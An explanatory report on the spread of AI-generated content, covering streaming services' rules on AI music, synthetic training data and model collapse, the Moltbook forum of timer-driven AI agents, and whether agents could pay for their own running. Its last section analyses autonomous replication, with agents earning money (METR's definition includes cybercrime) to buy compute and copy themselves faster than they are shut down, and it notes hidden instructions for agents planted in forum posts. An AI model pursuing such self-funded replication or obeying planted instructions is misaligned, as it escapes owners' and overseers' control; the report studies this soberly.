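| No royalties for fraudulent streams | In force by 2025 | Reward |
| Deletion of AI tracks used for fraud | Announced July 2026 | Reach and reward |
| Deletion of AI tracks with no streams for six months | Announced July 2026 | Data footprint |
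| Filter that removes AI music from search results | Planned for December 2026 | Reach |

None of these measures limits how many tracks people can upload, and deliveries rose ninefold after the first took effect. Deezer still pays for genuine plays. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, argues that AI music has value for people who choose to hear it, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*.

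The deletion rule can stop the stored catalogue from growing even if deliveries continue. If nobody played any of the 90,000 tracks that arrive each day, Deezer would delete each one after six months and never hold more than about 16 million of them. An uploader could get around the rule by having a bot play each track once every six months, but would then risk having the tracks deleted for fraud. Disk space is cheap, as the image figures showed, but Deezer has also stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI tracks.

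All the rules aimed at AI tracks depend on the detector, because people couldn't check the tracks themselves. If tracks last three minutes on average, listening to 180,000 a day would take 9,000 hours, or 1,125 people working eight-hour shifts. Deezer has just over 600 employees. Listeners also struggle to recognize AI music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of participants couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. Random guessing would identify all three songs correctly one time in eight, far more often than the 3% who succeeded, so the particular songs probably misled people.

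By Deezer's own figures, its detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At current volumes, that means about 180 missed AI tracks and at most nine wrongly flagged human tracks a day. New music generators could make these error rates worse, as newer language models did for text detectors. Apple promises in *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* that a person reviews every suspected case of fraud before the company removes a song, which is practical only because software selects the cases first.

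Apple also penalizes fraud. Apple Music executive Oliver Schusser credits the penalty with reducing fraud by 60% over time, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple doubled the penalty for extreme cases in February 2026.

Tidal stopped paying royalties for wholly AI-generated tracks on 15 July 2026, according to Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* (2026). AI tracks still made up 43% of deliveries to Tidal in the 90 days before its November announcement. The change didn't stop the uploads, but it may have had some effect, as Tidal has published no earlier share for comparison. One service has little influence on uploads because an uploader already sending a song to Spotify and Apple Music loses almost nothing by including Tidal.

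Tidal then said it would delete 27 to 29 million AI-generated tracks starting on 9 December and refuse new ones. Spotify has been less strict. Landymore (2026) reports in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* that Spotify removed more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations but left them on the service. Tidal's ban doesn't stop people from generating songs or uploading them to Spotify and Apple Music, which still accept them.

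## Models trained on their own output

Developers can train a new model on text written by an older one. This is the most direct way for AI systems to expand their own data, and developers have a reason to try it because the supply of human-written text is limited.

### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They did the work for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends.

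Villalobos and colleagues started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, those pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they ran a simulation that let each input vary, the median was 510 trillion. They judged 10 to 40% of web text good enough for training, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens, then raised the figure to 300 trillion by counting repeats, because a model can learn from the same text several times.

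Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Epoch had not revised these figures by May 2026, but published training runs have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 would have become about 86 trillion in 2026. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes runs of just over 30 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the stock. Developers of the most advanced models often keep their dataset sizes secret, as Villalobos and colleagues noted of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so those models may be much closer to using up the stock.

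Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At 1.8 joules per token and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a model could write as much using about $3 million of electricity, although the chips would cost far more than that. If the upper estimate of their output is right, Google's models already write 300 trillion tokens every six weeks. At the lower estimate, writing that many tokens would take them about six years.

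### Synthetic text in recent training sets

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a collection of 20 trillion, so up to about 40% of the collection was synthetic. Trinity Large trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion tokens. Most of the synthetic text restates material that was already on the web, because DatologyAI made it by selecting good web pages and having a model rephrase them, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher.

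*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company Nvidia, gives only a combined figure for filtered and synthetic web pages, which made up about 49% of the first phase of a 20-trillion-token training run and 38% of the second. Some of Nvidia's new data came from Qwen3, a family of models made by Alibaba. Nvidia also publishes training data, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's collection. A model's output can therefore reach a second developer's training set and then a third's, so models said to be trained on "their own output" are often trained on the output of other companies' models.

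Developers train models on model-written text because it improves test scores. Engineers at the Russian company Yandex tested this directly in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). A model trained repeatedly on encyclopedia pages containing the answers to a factual test scored 59.5%. Adding machine-written rewrites of those pages, along with questions about them, raised the score by 6.9 percentage points. Questions and answers without the original pages added only 0.1 points.

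In full-scale training, with longer runs and much more data, the expected gains didn't appear until Yandex rewrote a wider range of pages. Cost limited the rewriting to about 30% of the company's factual web text.

Nvidia reports a larger effect. In a test run of 100 billion tokens, adding synthetic questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. But the synthetic questions imitated the training portions of public question sets, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format rather than better knowledge of science.

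### Refitting a bell curve

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, examined what happens when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. They define model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, so that later models reflect the original data less accurately.

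The simplest example is a model that fits a bell curve to the heights of adults. It does this by calculating the average and variance of *M* measured heights, where the variance is the average squared distance from the average. The model then generates *M* new heights from its curve, a second model fits a curve to those, and so on, with no further measurements of real people.

A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the curve that makes the observed heights most probable. Its variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the shrinkage for one fit as (*M* − 1)/*M*. If the true variance is σ², then after *n* rounds

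expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ.

With *M* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most runs keep less than this, because a few with unusually wide curves raise the average. A typical run keeps about 13%.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The random errors of successive rounds multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the starting value. The center of the curve also drifts, since no new measurements correct it.

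Larger samples greatly slow the process. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds keep 99.99% of the variance. *Position* (2025) shows the same effect with a list of *N* equally likely items, where the expected number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the sample size times ln *N*. *Position* concludes that this model, taken at face value, means total collapse poses virtually no threat at present. With a billion samples, collapse would take billions of rounds, and developers train at most a few generations a year.

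Rare items disappear much sooner than common ones. An item that makes up one part in *M* of the data has about a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of *M*, and once it is missing, later models can't recover it. A model could lose an uncommon disease or a dialect word while its average performance still looked normal. Shumailov and colleagues call this early model collapse.

Language models also make errors that larger samples don't remove. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to heights with two peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. The estimate of billions of rounds leaves out both problems, so it is too optimistic for real models.

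### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. In each round, the model took 64 tokens at a time and generated the next 64, and the next model trained on that output. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

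Later models trained without any of the original text still learned part of the task but performed worse, a drop the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round of training included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones.

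Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size for the next round of training. Error on unseen stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones.

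The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. In a control experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with a synthetic set that grew each round, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in these tests, so the experiment shows that models can preserve a given dataset, but not whether they can preserve the full variety of human writing. Images were harder to preserve. With accumulated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

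A linear model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why accumulation helps. Each round adds a new random error. If new data replace the old, each error counts in full, so after *n* rounds the squared error is *n* times that of the first round. If data accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so its error is weighted by 1/*i* and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … keeps the total below 1.645 times the first round's squared error. The error from a purely synthetic dataset that grows each round falls in between, because round *i* adds 1/*i*.

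| Rounds | New data replace the old | Synthetic set grows, old data discarded | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The entries are multiples of the first round's squared error. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the contrast holds for almost every individual run, not just on average.

Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on how collapse is defined. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation avoids it if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In the linear model, 100 batches of real data would reduce the squared error to about a hundredth of its first value. One real batch and 99 synthetic ones leave it at 1.63 times the first value,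 more than 160 times the error with only real data, so the model has collapsed by the second definition but not the first. Accumulation preserves what the model learned from the real batch, but the synthetic batches add no new information about the world.

### When people keep writing

New web crawls collect both fresh human writing and AI text, and developers can't reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer analyzed this situation for a model that fits a bell curve. In each round, some new samples come from the latest model and the rest from the real distribution, and samples from every round stay in the training pool. The fitted curve approaches the true one if the share of real data among new samples is fixed at any level above zero, or if it shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

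The speed depends on whether AI produces more than half of each new batch. Below half, the error in the average falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, their update rule implies that the squared error after *t* rounds falls roughly in proportion to

*t*^(−2(1 − α)).

With 90% synthetic data, the exponent is −0.2, so halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data is real. The studies of web text estimate that AI produces between about a third and a half of new material, which is still on the safer side of this threshold. But the threshold comes from a bell curve and a single model, so it is at best a rough guide to the web, where many models produce text.

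Old data still matter when new human data arrive. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each training round used only fresh real samples and samples from the current model. With 10% real data, errors built up and the model drifted away from the original distribution. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which biased sample selection sped up collapse, and notes that even accumulating data across rounds prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions.

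The developers' reports are consistent with this research. The developers train on mixtures that contain a great deal of human text, filter the text that models write, and test whether that text helps. None of them trains a long chain of models only on model output, so their good results are not evidence that such a chain would work.

### A clinical corpus with 2.5 billion tokens

A large synthetic dataset may contain little that is new, even before anyone trains on it. In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) examined the output of a system that turned 167,034 patient descriptions into 2.51 billion tokens of structured medical data. The data included lists of symptoms and drugs, links between them, summaries, and questions with reasoned answers.

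| Part of the output | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original patient descriptions, counted once | 104 million | 4.2% |
| Model-written text that appears once | 169 million | 6.7% |
| Model-written text that repeats other output | 298 million | 11.9% |
| Further copies of the patient descriptions | 1,695 million | 67.5% |
| Identifiers and standard labels | 245 million | 9.7% |

Lazem and Teahan count the first two rows, 10.9% of the total, as unique content usable for training. People wrote more than a third of that, so only 6.7% of the corpus was new text from the model.

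The software, rather than the model, made the copies by attaching text from the patient's description whenever the system saved a question or a link between two findings. This made the files larger but took almost no computation. The repeated text that the model wrote did take computation, and it made up 64% of the free text the model generated. The whole corpus required about 1,200 hours of GPU time.

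The system wrote one summary per patient, without attaching the description, and repeated almost no text across the summaries. It reused stock phrases most in the recommendations, where 71% of the tokens were duplicates.

Complicated cases yielded more questions, so their descriptions were repeated more often and would have carried extra weight in training. After Lazem and Teahan removed the duplicates, a medical language model trained on the same number of tokens recognized diseases better on outside tests.

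Even the 6.7% may overstate how much the model added. Lazem and Teahan matched identical strings, so a sentence that restated a known fact in new words counted as unique. A looser match on a sample of the model's text lowered the unique share only from 57.8% to 56.3%. But that test measures similarity in wording, so it can't determine whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

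### What rewriting can't add

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on what any amount of rewriting can achieve. Let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* the data that a model learned from and *Z* the text it writes. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

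Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right 90% of the time writes down the result. The result contains one bit of information, and the note carries 0.53 bits about it. A model that has seen only the note could write a thousand articles about the toss, but together they would carry at most 0.53 bits about the result. A second witness who also saw the coin could add information.

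Yandex's results are consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information a text contains but not how easily a model learns it. The rewritten encyclopedia pages held no facts about the world beyond those in the originals and in the model that rewrote them, but a model trained on the same facts in several forms retained more of them.

The limit holds only if nothing from outside *Y* enters the loop. An experiment breaks this condition because a measurement depends directly on the world. A model might suggest a thousand chemical compounds based on what it has read, and a laboratory could then test them and find that three work, a fact nobody had written down.

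A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules, can give a model new information even though the rules already determine the result. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from the result, but a real model has limited time and often judges wrong proofs to be correct. The result of a game also gives new information to a player who can't calculate every possible sequence of moves.

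The amount of information in a pass-or-fail verdict depends on the difficulty of the task. If one in 1,000 of a model's proofs passes, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. A thousand attempts might take a million tokens and yield about 11 bits from the verdicts, plus one correct proof to train on. If half the proofs pass, each verdict carries one bit, almost 90 times as much.

Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where answers can be checked. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. Ordinary prose has no comparable check. A model can review its own writing, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that the gains usually run out after a few rounds and that faulty reflection can reinforce a mistaken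 belief. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably need to learn from the real world, including from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. Experiments take time and equipment, so experimental data can't grow as fast as text.

### Who chooses the tasks, the checks and the budget

Models already write many of their own training tasks. Yandex's training data include problems and solutions that models generated from scratch, and AlphaZero produced its games without a person requesting each one. Such a run can continue for a long time without anyone prompting it, but it follows instructions that people gave in advance. A program they wrote starts each new task or game and stops when it reaches the planned amount.

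People also decide what the tasks are about. Nvidia's staff wanted better results in law, so they chose collections of court decisions, contracts and regulations and had models write questions about them. In a test run, this raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. The staff also chose the filters that removed badly formatted or duplicate questions. Yandex's engineers tried several ways of rewriting text and kept the three that worked best.

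Developers are automating some of these decisions. Poolside used to set the proportions of its data sources by hand, but it automated the process for its later model. Its training system also replaces failed machines and resumes work without human help. But none of the developers describes a model deciding how much computing time it should have. Yandex generated rewrites for only 30% of its factual web text because that was all it was willing to pay for.

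This is too much material for people to read. Eight trillion tokens are about six trillion words, which would take 200,000 people a year of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Developers instead check it with filters, with smaller models that score documents, and with test runs that show how a new dataset changes a model's results.

This kind of oversight can catch serious defects that standard tests miss. Yandex trained a model on synthetic questions about long documents, and its scores on standard long-document tests went up. But the engineers worried that the model had come to rely too heavily on whatever documents it was given, so they built a test that paired factual questions with irrelevant documents. The irrelevant documents reduced its scores by 30 to 40%. Adding training examples with irrelevant documents cut the loss to 10%.

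## Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post on a timer

In the training loops above, people fix the amount of data in advance, but Moltbook has no planned end. This public forum opened on 27 January 2026 and works like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments while people mostly watch. The agents read one another's posts before they write, so one agent's output could in principle keep prompting others to write without anyone telling them to.

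### How an agent comes to post

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to other software. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how the timer works. An agent's owner schedules a recurring job, and each time it runs, OpenClaw sends the agent a short instruction. The agent opens a text file called HEARTBEAT.md and follows the steps in it, such as checking its notifications and answering comments on its posts. It then does nothing until the job runs again.

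Moltbook's instruction file sets a minimum of four hours between visits, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). On each visit, the agent browses the forum and may post, comment or stay silent. A four-hour interval allows six visits a day, but owners can choose another interval. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* woke every 20 minutes, and the researchers restarted stalled sessions by hand. OpenClaw can also wake an agent immediately when another agent mentions it.

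An agent's owner pays for its tokens, including those it uses to read the forum and decide not to post. The owner also writes the files that, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The timer therefore acts as a standing instruction from the owner. Without explicit instructions, OpenClaw agents may do very little. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The researchers suspected technical faults, but the agents did not show more initiative after the set-up was fixed.

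### The alarm of early 2026

Within days of the launch, agents had posted claims to be conscious, manifestos against humanity and the founding text of a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Li recounts that Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, described it as among the "most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

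In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) counted one post on the forum on 27 January, 44 the next day, about 400 the day after and about 7,400 on 30 January. But the forum gained wide public attention on 30 January, so the jump may only reflect people who had just heard of it and connected their agents.

Moltbook also claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which found the forum's database open to anyone, reported that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering agents in bulk with a script. According to Li, the news site 404 Media found that the open database also let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back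 to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the forum.

### Eight months of activity

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents between Moltbook's launch and 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch period, then fell more than tenfold. By the end, only a few dozen new agents were joining each day. The paper describes the early surge as a temporary effect of the launch rather than sustained exponential growth.

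Other studies provide daily counts for the months in between. The February figure below comes from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026), and the spring figure comes from *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026).

| Period | Posts per day |
|---|---|
| 28 January | 44 |
| 30 January | About 7,400 |
| 9 February (peak) | 371,221 |
| 19 April to 3 May | About 13,500 |
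| Early October | About 10,000 |

From June onward, the crawler that De Marzo and colleagues used missed about 15% of new posts, far too few to explain the fall.

Most posts in the February peak were transactions in crypto tokens (tradable digital coins, unrelated to the tokens that models process), not conversation. Ayan classed 62.8% of posts up to 29 March, and 96% of those on 9 February, as such transactions. In a typical case, an agent "mints" coins by posting a line of code that specifies an amount, such as 100. A separate website reads the posts and credits the coins to the agent, and anyone who has linked a digital wallet can then claim them. Outside developers, not Moltbook, introduced the scheme.

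These posts could earn money without an audience, like the songs in Michael Smith's royalty scheme, and only 8.2% of them received any comment. About 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, so minting probably also explains much of the weekly peak in active agents.

By spring, a small group of accounts wrote most of the posts. Cha and Kim counted 3,479 accounts that posted over 15 days, and the most active tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts. Accounts in that tenth averaged about 30 posts a day, five times the rate of an agent that posts every four hours. The busiest account posted every 3.4 minutes. At 30 posts a day, about 330 accounts could produce the forum's whole October output, so a steady volume doesn't require many interested owners.

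Moltbook probably stopped growing because too few people were willing to run an agent there. A shortage of chips or electricity can't have been the reason, because other AI services kept expanding during the same months. None of these studies collected owners' reasons for leaving, so we can't tell whether they got bored, stopped earning from minting or no longer wanted to pay for tokens.

### Li's test of autonomy

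Li tried to work out from the timing of posts whether a timer or a person had prompted them. An agent on a timer should post at even intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval.

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours between posts, but its standard deviation is 5.2 hours, so it scores 1.3.

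Li could score only the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts that had at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous posting, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li interprets as human influence. The other 29.9% fell in between.

A low score is good evidence of a timer. *Autoreflection* (2026), a reply to Li, accepts this because hardly anyone would post on the minute around the clock for a week. But an agent on a timer is still following its owner's standing instructions, so a low score isn't evidence that the agent is expanding its output autonomously.

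High scores are harder to interpret. *Autoreflection* points out that an agent may post at odd times because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests and it had to retry, its owner shut the laptop or ran out of tokens, or it chose not to post on some visits.

We can calculate the effect of skipped visits. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. In the long run,

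coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*).

The agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. It scores 0.71 if it posts on half of them and 0.95 if it posts on a tenth. Li would put both cases in the middle group, even though nobody intervened.

Skipped visits alone can't push the long-run score above 1, but an outage can. According to Li, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach. An agent with 60 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has an average interval of 4.7 hours and a standard deviation of 5.1 hours, so it scores 1.09 and counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than one second. If the outage stayed in the data, regular agents like this one would be in the wrong group.

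Li compared timing with two other signals that could have supported this interpretation. One came from searching the posts for advertising, reports of finished tasks and exaggerated talk of being an AI, and the other from classifying the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither signal was associated with timing (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both). Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but the result fits equally well if irregular timing has little to do with human involvement. The phrase search was crude, though, so its failure to find a link is only weak evidence against Li's interpretation.

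### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li acknowledges that the main support for the timing test must therefore come from the shutdown. Owners had to renew their agents' login credentials before the agents could post again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, versus 36.9% of all accounts in the comparison. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first.

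But every agent needed its owner to log it in again. An agent's quick return suggests that its owner was attentive, but the owner may still have left each post to the timer. The outage may also have produced the result by itself. An account that posted before the outage and soon after it has a long gap in its record, which raises its score, while an account that joined later has no such gap.

Elsewhere in the paper, Li concludes the opposite, that timer-driven agents resumed before people did. Li bases this on the share of active accounts that were regular, which rose from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The first period overlaps the outage and the second falls almost entirely after it, so the outage could also explain this difference.

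Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, not 44. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) uses an archive in which comments resume on 2 February, 33 hours before Li's restart time. The archive also contains 38,166 posts from a 42-hour period mostly within Li's outage. If the forum was running for part of that time, the order in which accounts returned is not a reliable test.

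Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism. Li could classify only four of the six accounts by timing, and none was clearly regular. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, four chosen at random would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Stewart's work on the screenshots is better evidence that people staged some of the posts that caused the alarm.

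### Spam in the comments

Some accounts were clearly running scripts. Four of them wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February, almost all on that one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single script was working through a list of posts. But their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, so Li can't say whether one person ran all four.

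Their share of comments then dropped to 0.5%. Li's abstract says the drop followed an intervention by the platform, but the body of the paper reports only that the accounts stopped. The 32.4% also may not hold for the whole forum, because Ayan counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than ten times as many as Li had collected by then.

Other spammers kept the comment count high. De Marzo and colleagues found that bots had flooded 33,578 posts, or 0.8% of the total, with about 10 million comments. Those threads hold around half of the 19.6 million comments.

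### Replies and the reproduction number

The best direct evidence on the reproduction number (how many further outputs each output triggers) comes from replies. In the archive's first week, Eziz found that a post with any comments received 5.57 direct replies on average. Each of those received 0.153 replies, and each comment at the next level received 0.008. An average discussion therefore had

5.57 × (1 + 0.153 + 0.153 × 0.008) ≈ 6.43 comments,

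which matches the average that Eziz observed. Holtz found even fewer replies between comments in the first three and a half days, at 0.07 per comment.

Two papers measured the depth of discussions in different ways, so their results can both be true. Li reports that 93.8% of comments reply directly to a post. De Marzo and colleagues looked at the deepest comment in each discussion with at least 25 comments, and found that these discussions typically reach three levels and only 13.2% are completely flat. For example, a discussion with 47 direct replies to a post, two replies to those and one reply below that is three levels deep, even though 94% of its comments are direct replies.

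De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion with 100 times as many comments is only about 1.6 times as deep. It would be about ten times as deep if each comment triggered exactly one more on average. Two-way exchanges are also rare. *Form Without Function* (2026) found them in 3.3% of the pairs of agents in contact, compared with 22% on Twitter.

Chains of comments on Moltbook thus have a reproduction number far below 1 and soon die out. The number for the forum as a whole could be higher, because an agent may read a post and then write a new one elsewhere. The data link comments to their replies, but don't link posts to the posts that inspired them. Eziz's archive contains about 1.9 comments per post, so if comments were the only route from one post to the next, more than half of the comments would have to trigger a new post for the forum to sustain itself. That seems unlikely, but none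 of these studies measured it.

The reply counts may also include replies that nothing on the forum triggered. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) explains a standard model that divides events into "immigrants", which arrive from outside, and "offspring", which earlier events trigger. An agent that wakes on its timer and comments on the newest post might have commented on something else if that post hadn't existed. Its comment looks like offspring in the data even though the timer caused it. Timers are less likely to explain replies to comments, half of which arrived within 4.55 seconds in Eziz's data. That speed suggests software that reacts to new comments, although Eziz notes that agents running in scheduled batches could produce the same pattern.

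Total volume also can't distinguish posts started by timers and people from posts prompted by other posts. At a reproduction number of 0, the October output of 10,000 posts a day would require 10,000 posts a day from timers and people. At 0.8, it would require 2,000, since each would lead to five posts in total, including itself. The decline since February is compatible with both values, and even with a number that was briefly above 1, if owners then switched their agents off.

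*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the content of an agent's posts barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents it had interacted with. This makes it less likely that agents strongly influence one another, but an agent could still respond to others by posting more often without changing what it writes about. A better test would switch off the timers of a random group of agents and measure whether the other agents posted less.

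### Reading the posts and stopping the agents

People could still read everything that agents post on Moltbook. Ayan found that posts in ordinary language average about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. At 250 words a minute, 14 people could read 10,000 such posts in an eight-hour day. On the peak day, agents made 371,221 posts, but all except about 14,700 were token transactions, which software can easily filter out. The several tens of thousands of comments posted each day would add to the work.

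Readers can't tell from a post who is behind it. *When Agents Talk* describes how people got around Moltbook's checks on agents to run spam campaigns and hide instructions for agents in their posts. Early on, the forum also didn't limit how often an account could post.

Stopping the agents is easier than identifying their owners. An owner can delete the scheduled job or stop paying for tokens. The forum's operators can also lock out all the agents at once by cancelling their login credentials. They did this after the security breach, and Li reports that the agents then needed their owners' help to return.

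## Whether an AI agent can pay for its own running

Moltbook's agents stop when their owners stop paying for tokens. To keep running without an owner, an agent would have to get and keep money, computing power, and accounts for buying and selling. For output to grow, it would also have to earn enough to set up copies of itself.

### The condition for growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was testing in 2023 whether AI agents could pay for their own running. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" partly as the ability to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and to use it to obtain more computing power. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and other researchers described a similar process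 in 2023, in which an AI system earns revenue, buys resources and copies itself, and the larger group of agents then earns more.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the first requirement as an inequality. An agent funds itself when, over a chosen period,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Growth requires a surplus on top of that. Suppose an agent earns *e* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Setting up a copy costs *K* dollars, including the money the copy starts with, and an agent runs for *L* days on average before someone shuts it down. If it spends its whole surplus on copies, it can pay for

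*R* = (*e* − *c*) × *L* ÷ *K*

copies. This is the reproduction number again, for agents instead of outputs. It is above 1 when

*e* > *c* + *K* ÷ *L*.

If an agent costs $86 a day to run and $300 to copy, and lasts 30 days on average, it has to earn more than $96 a day to keep the population from dying out. At $90 a day it covers its running costs but saves only $120 over its lifetime, enough for 0.4 of a copy, so the population dies out. If companies shut agents down after three days on average, the threshold rises to $186 a day. This calculation is equivalent to Qu and colleagues' condition for survival, which is that agents start copies faster than others take them down.

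A copy of an agent doesn't have to include the model. The program and instruction files are small, and the new agent can buy tokens from the same provider as the old one. The cost of making a copy is then mostly the money the new agent starts with.

Agents could sell their services to one another, but this would bring no new money into the group, which must pay outsiders for chips and electricity. The group therefore needs outside customers, and for now those are people and their companies. An agent that pays for itself through sales would still depend on human money, so it would be autonomous only in a weaker sense than the one defined at the start. It would stop running if nobody wanted to buy its services, though no single person could stop it by refusing to pay.

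### What a day of running costs

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pause produces 4.3 million tokens a day, about 3.2 million words. At $20 per million output tokens, that costs $86, not counting input tokens.

An agent's input can easily cost more than its output. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each on a different model, that ran for up to three days and used 274 million input tokens and 7.2 million output tokens. The bill was about $2,800, of which the output would account for $144 at $20 per million tokens. The average cost was at least $133 per agent per day, although these agents produced less than a tenth as much output as the agent in the example and most were inactive for much of the time.

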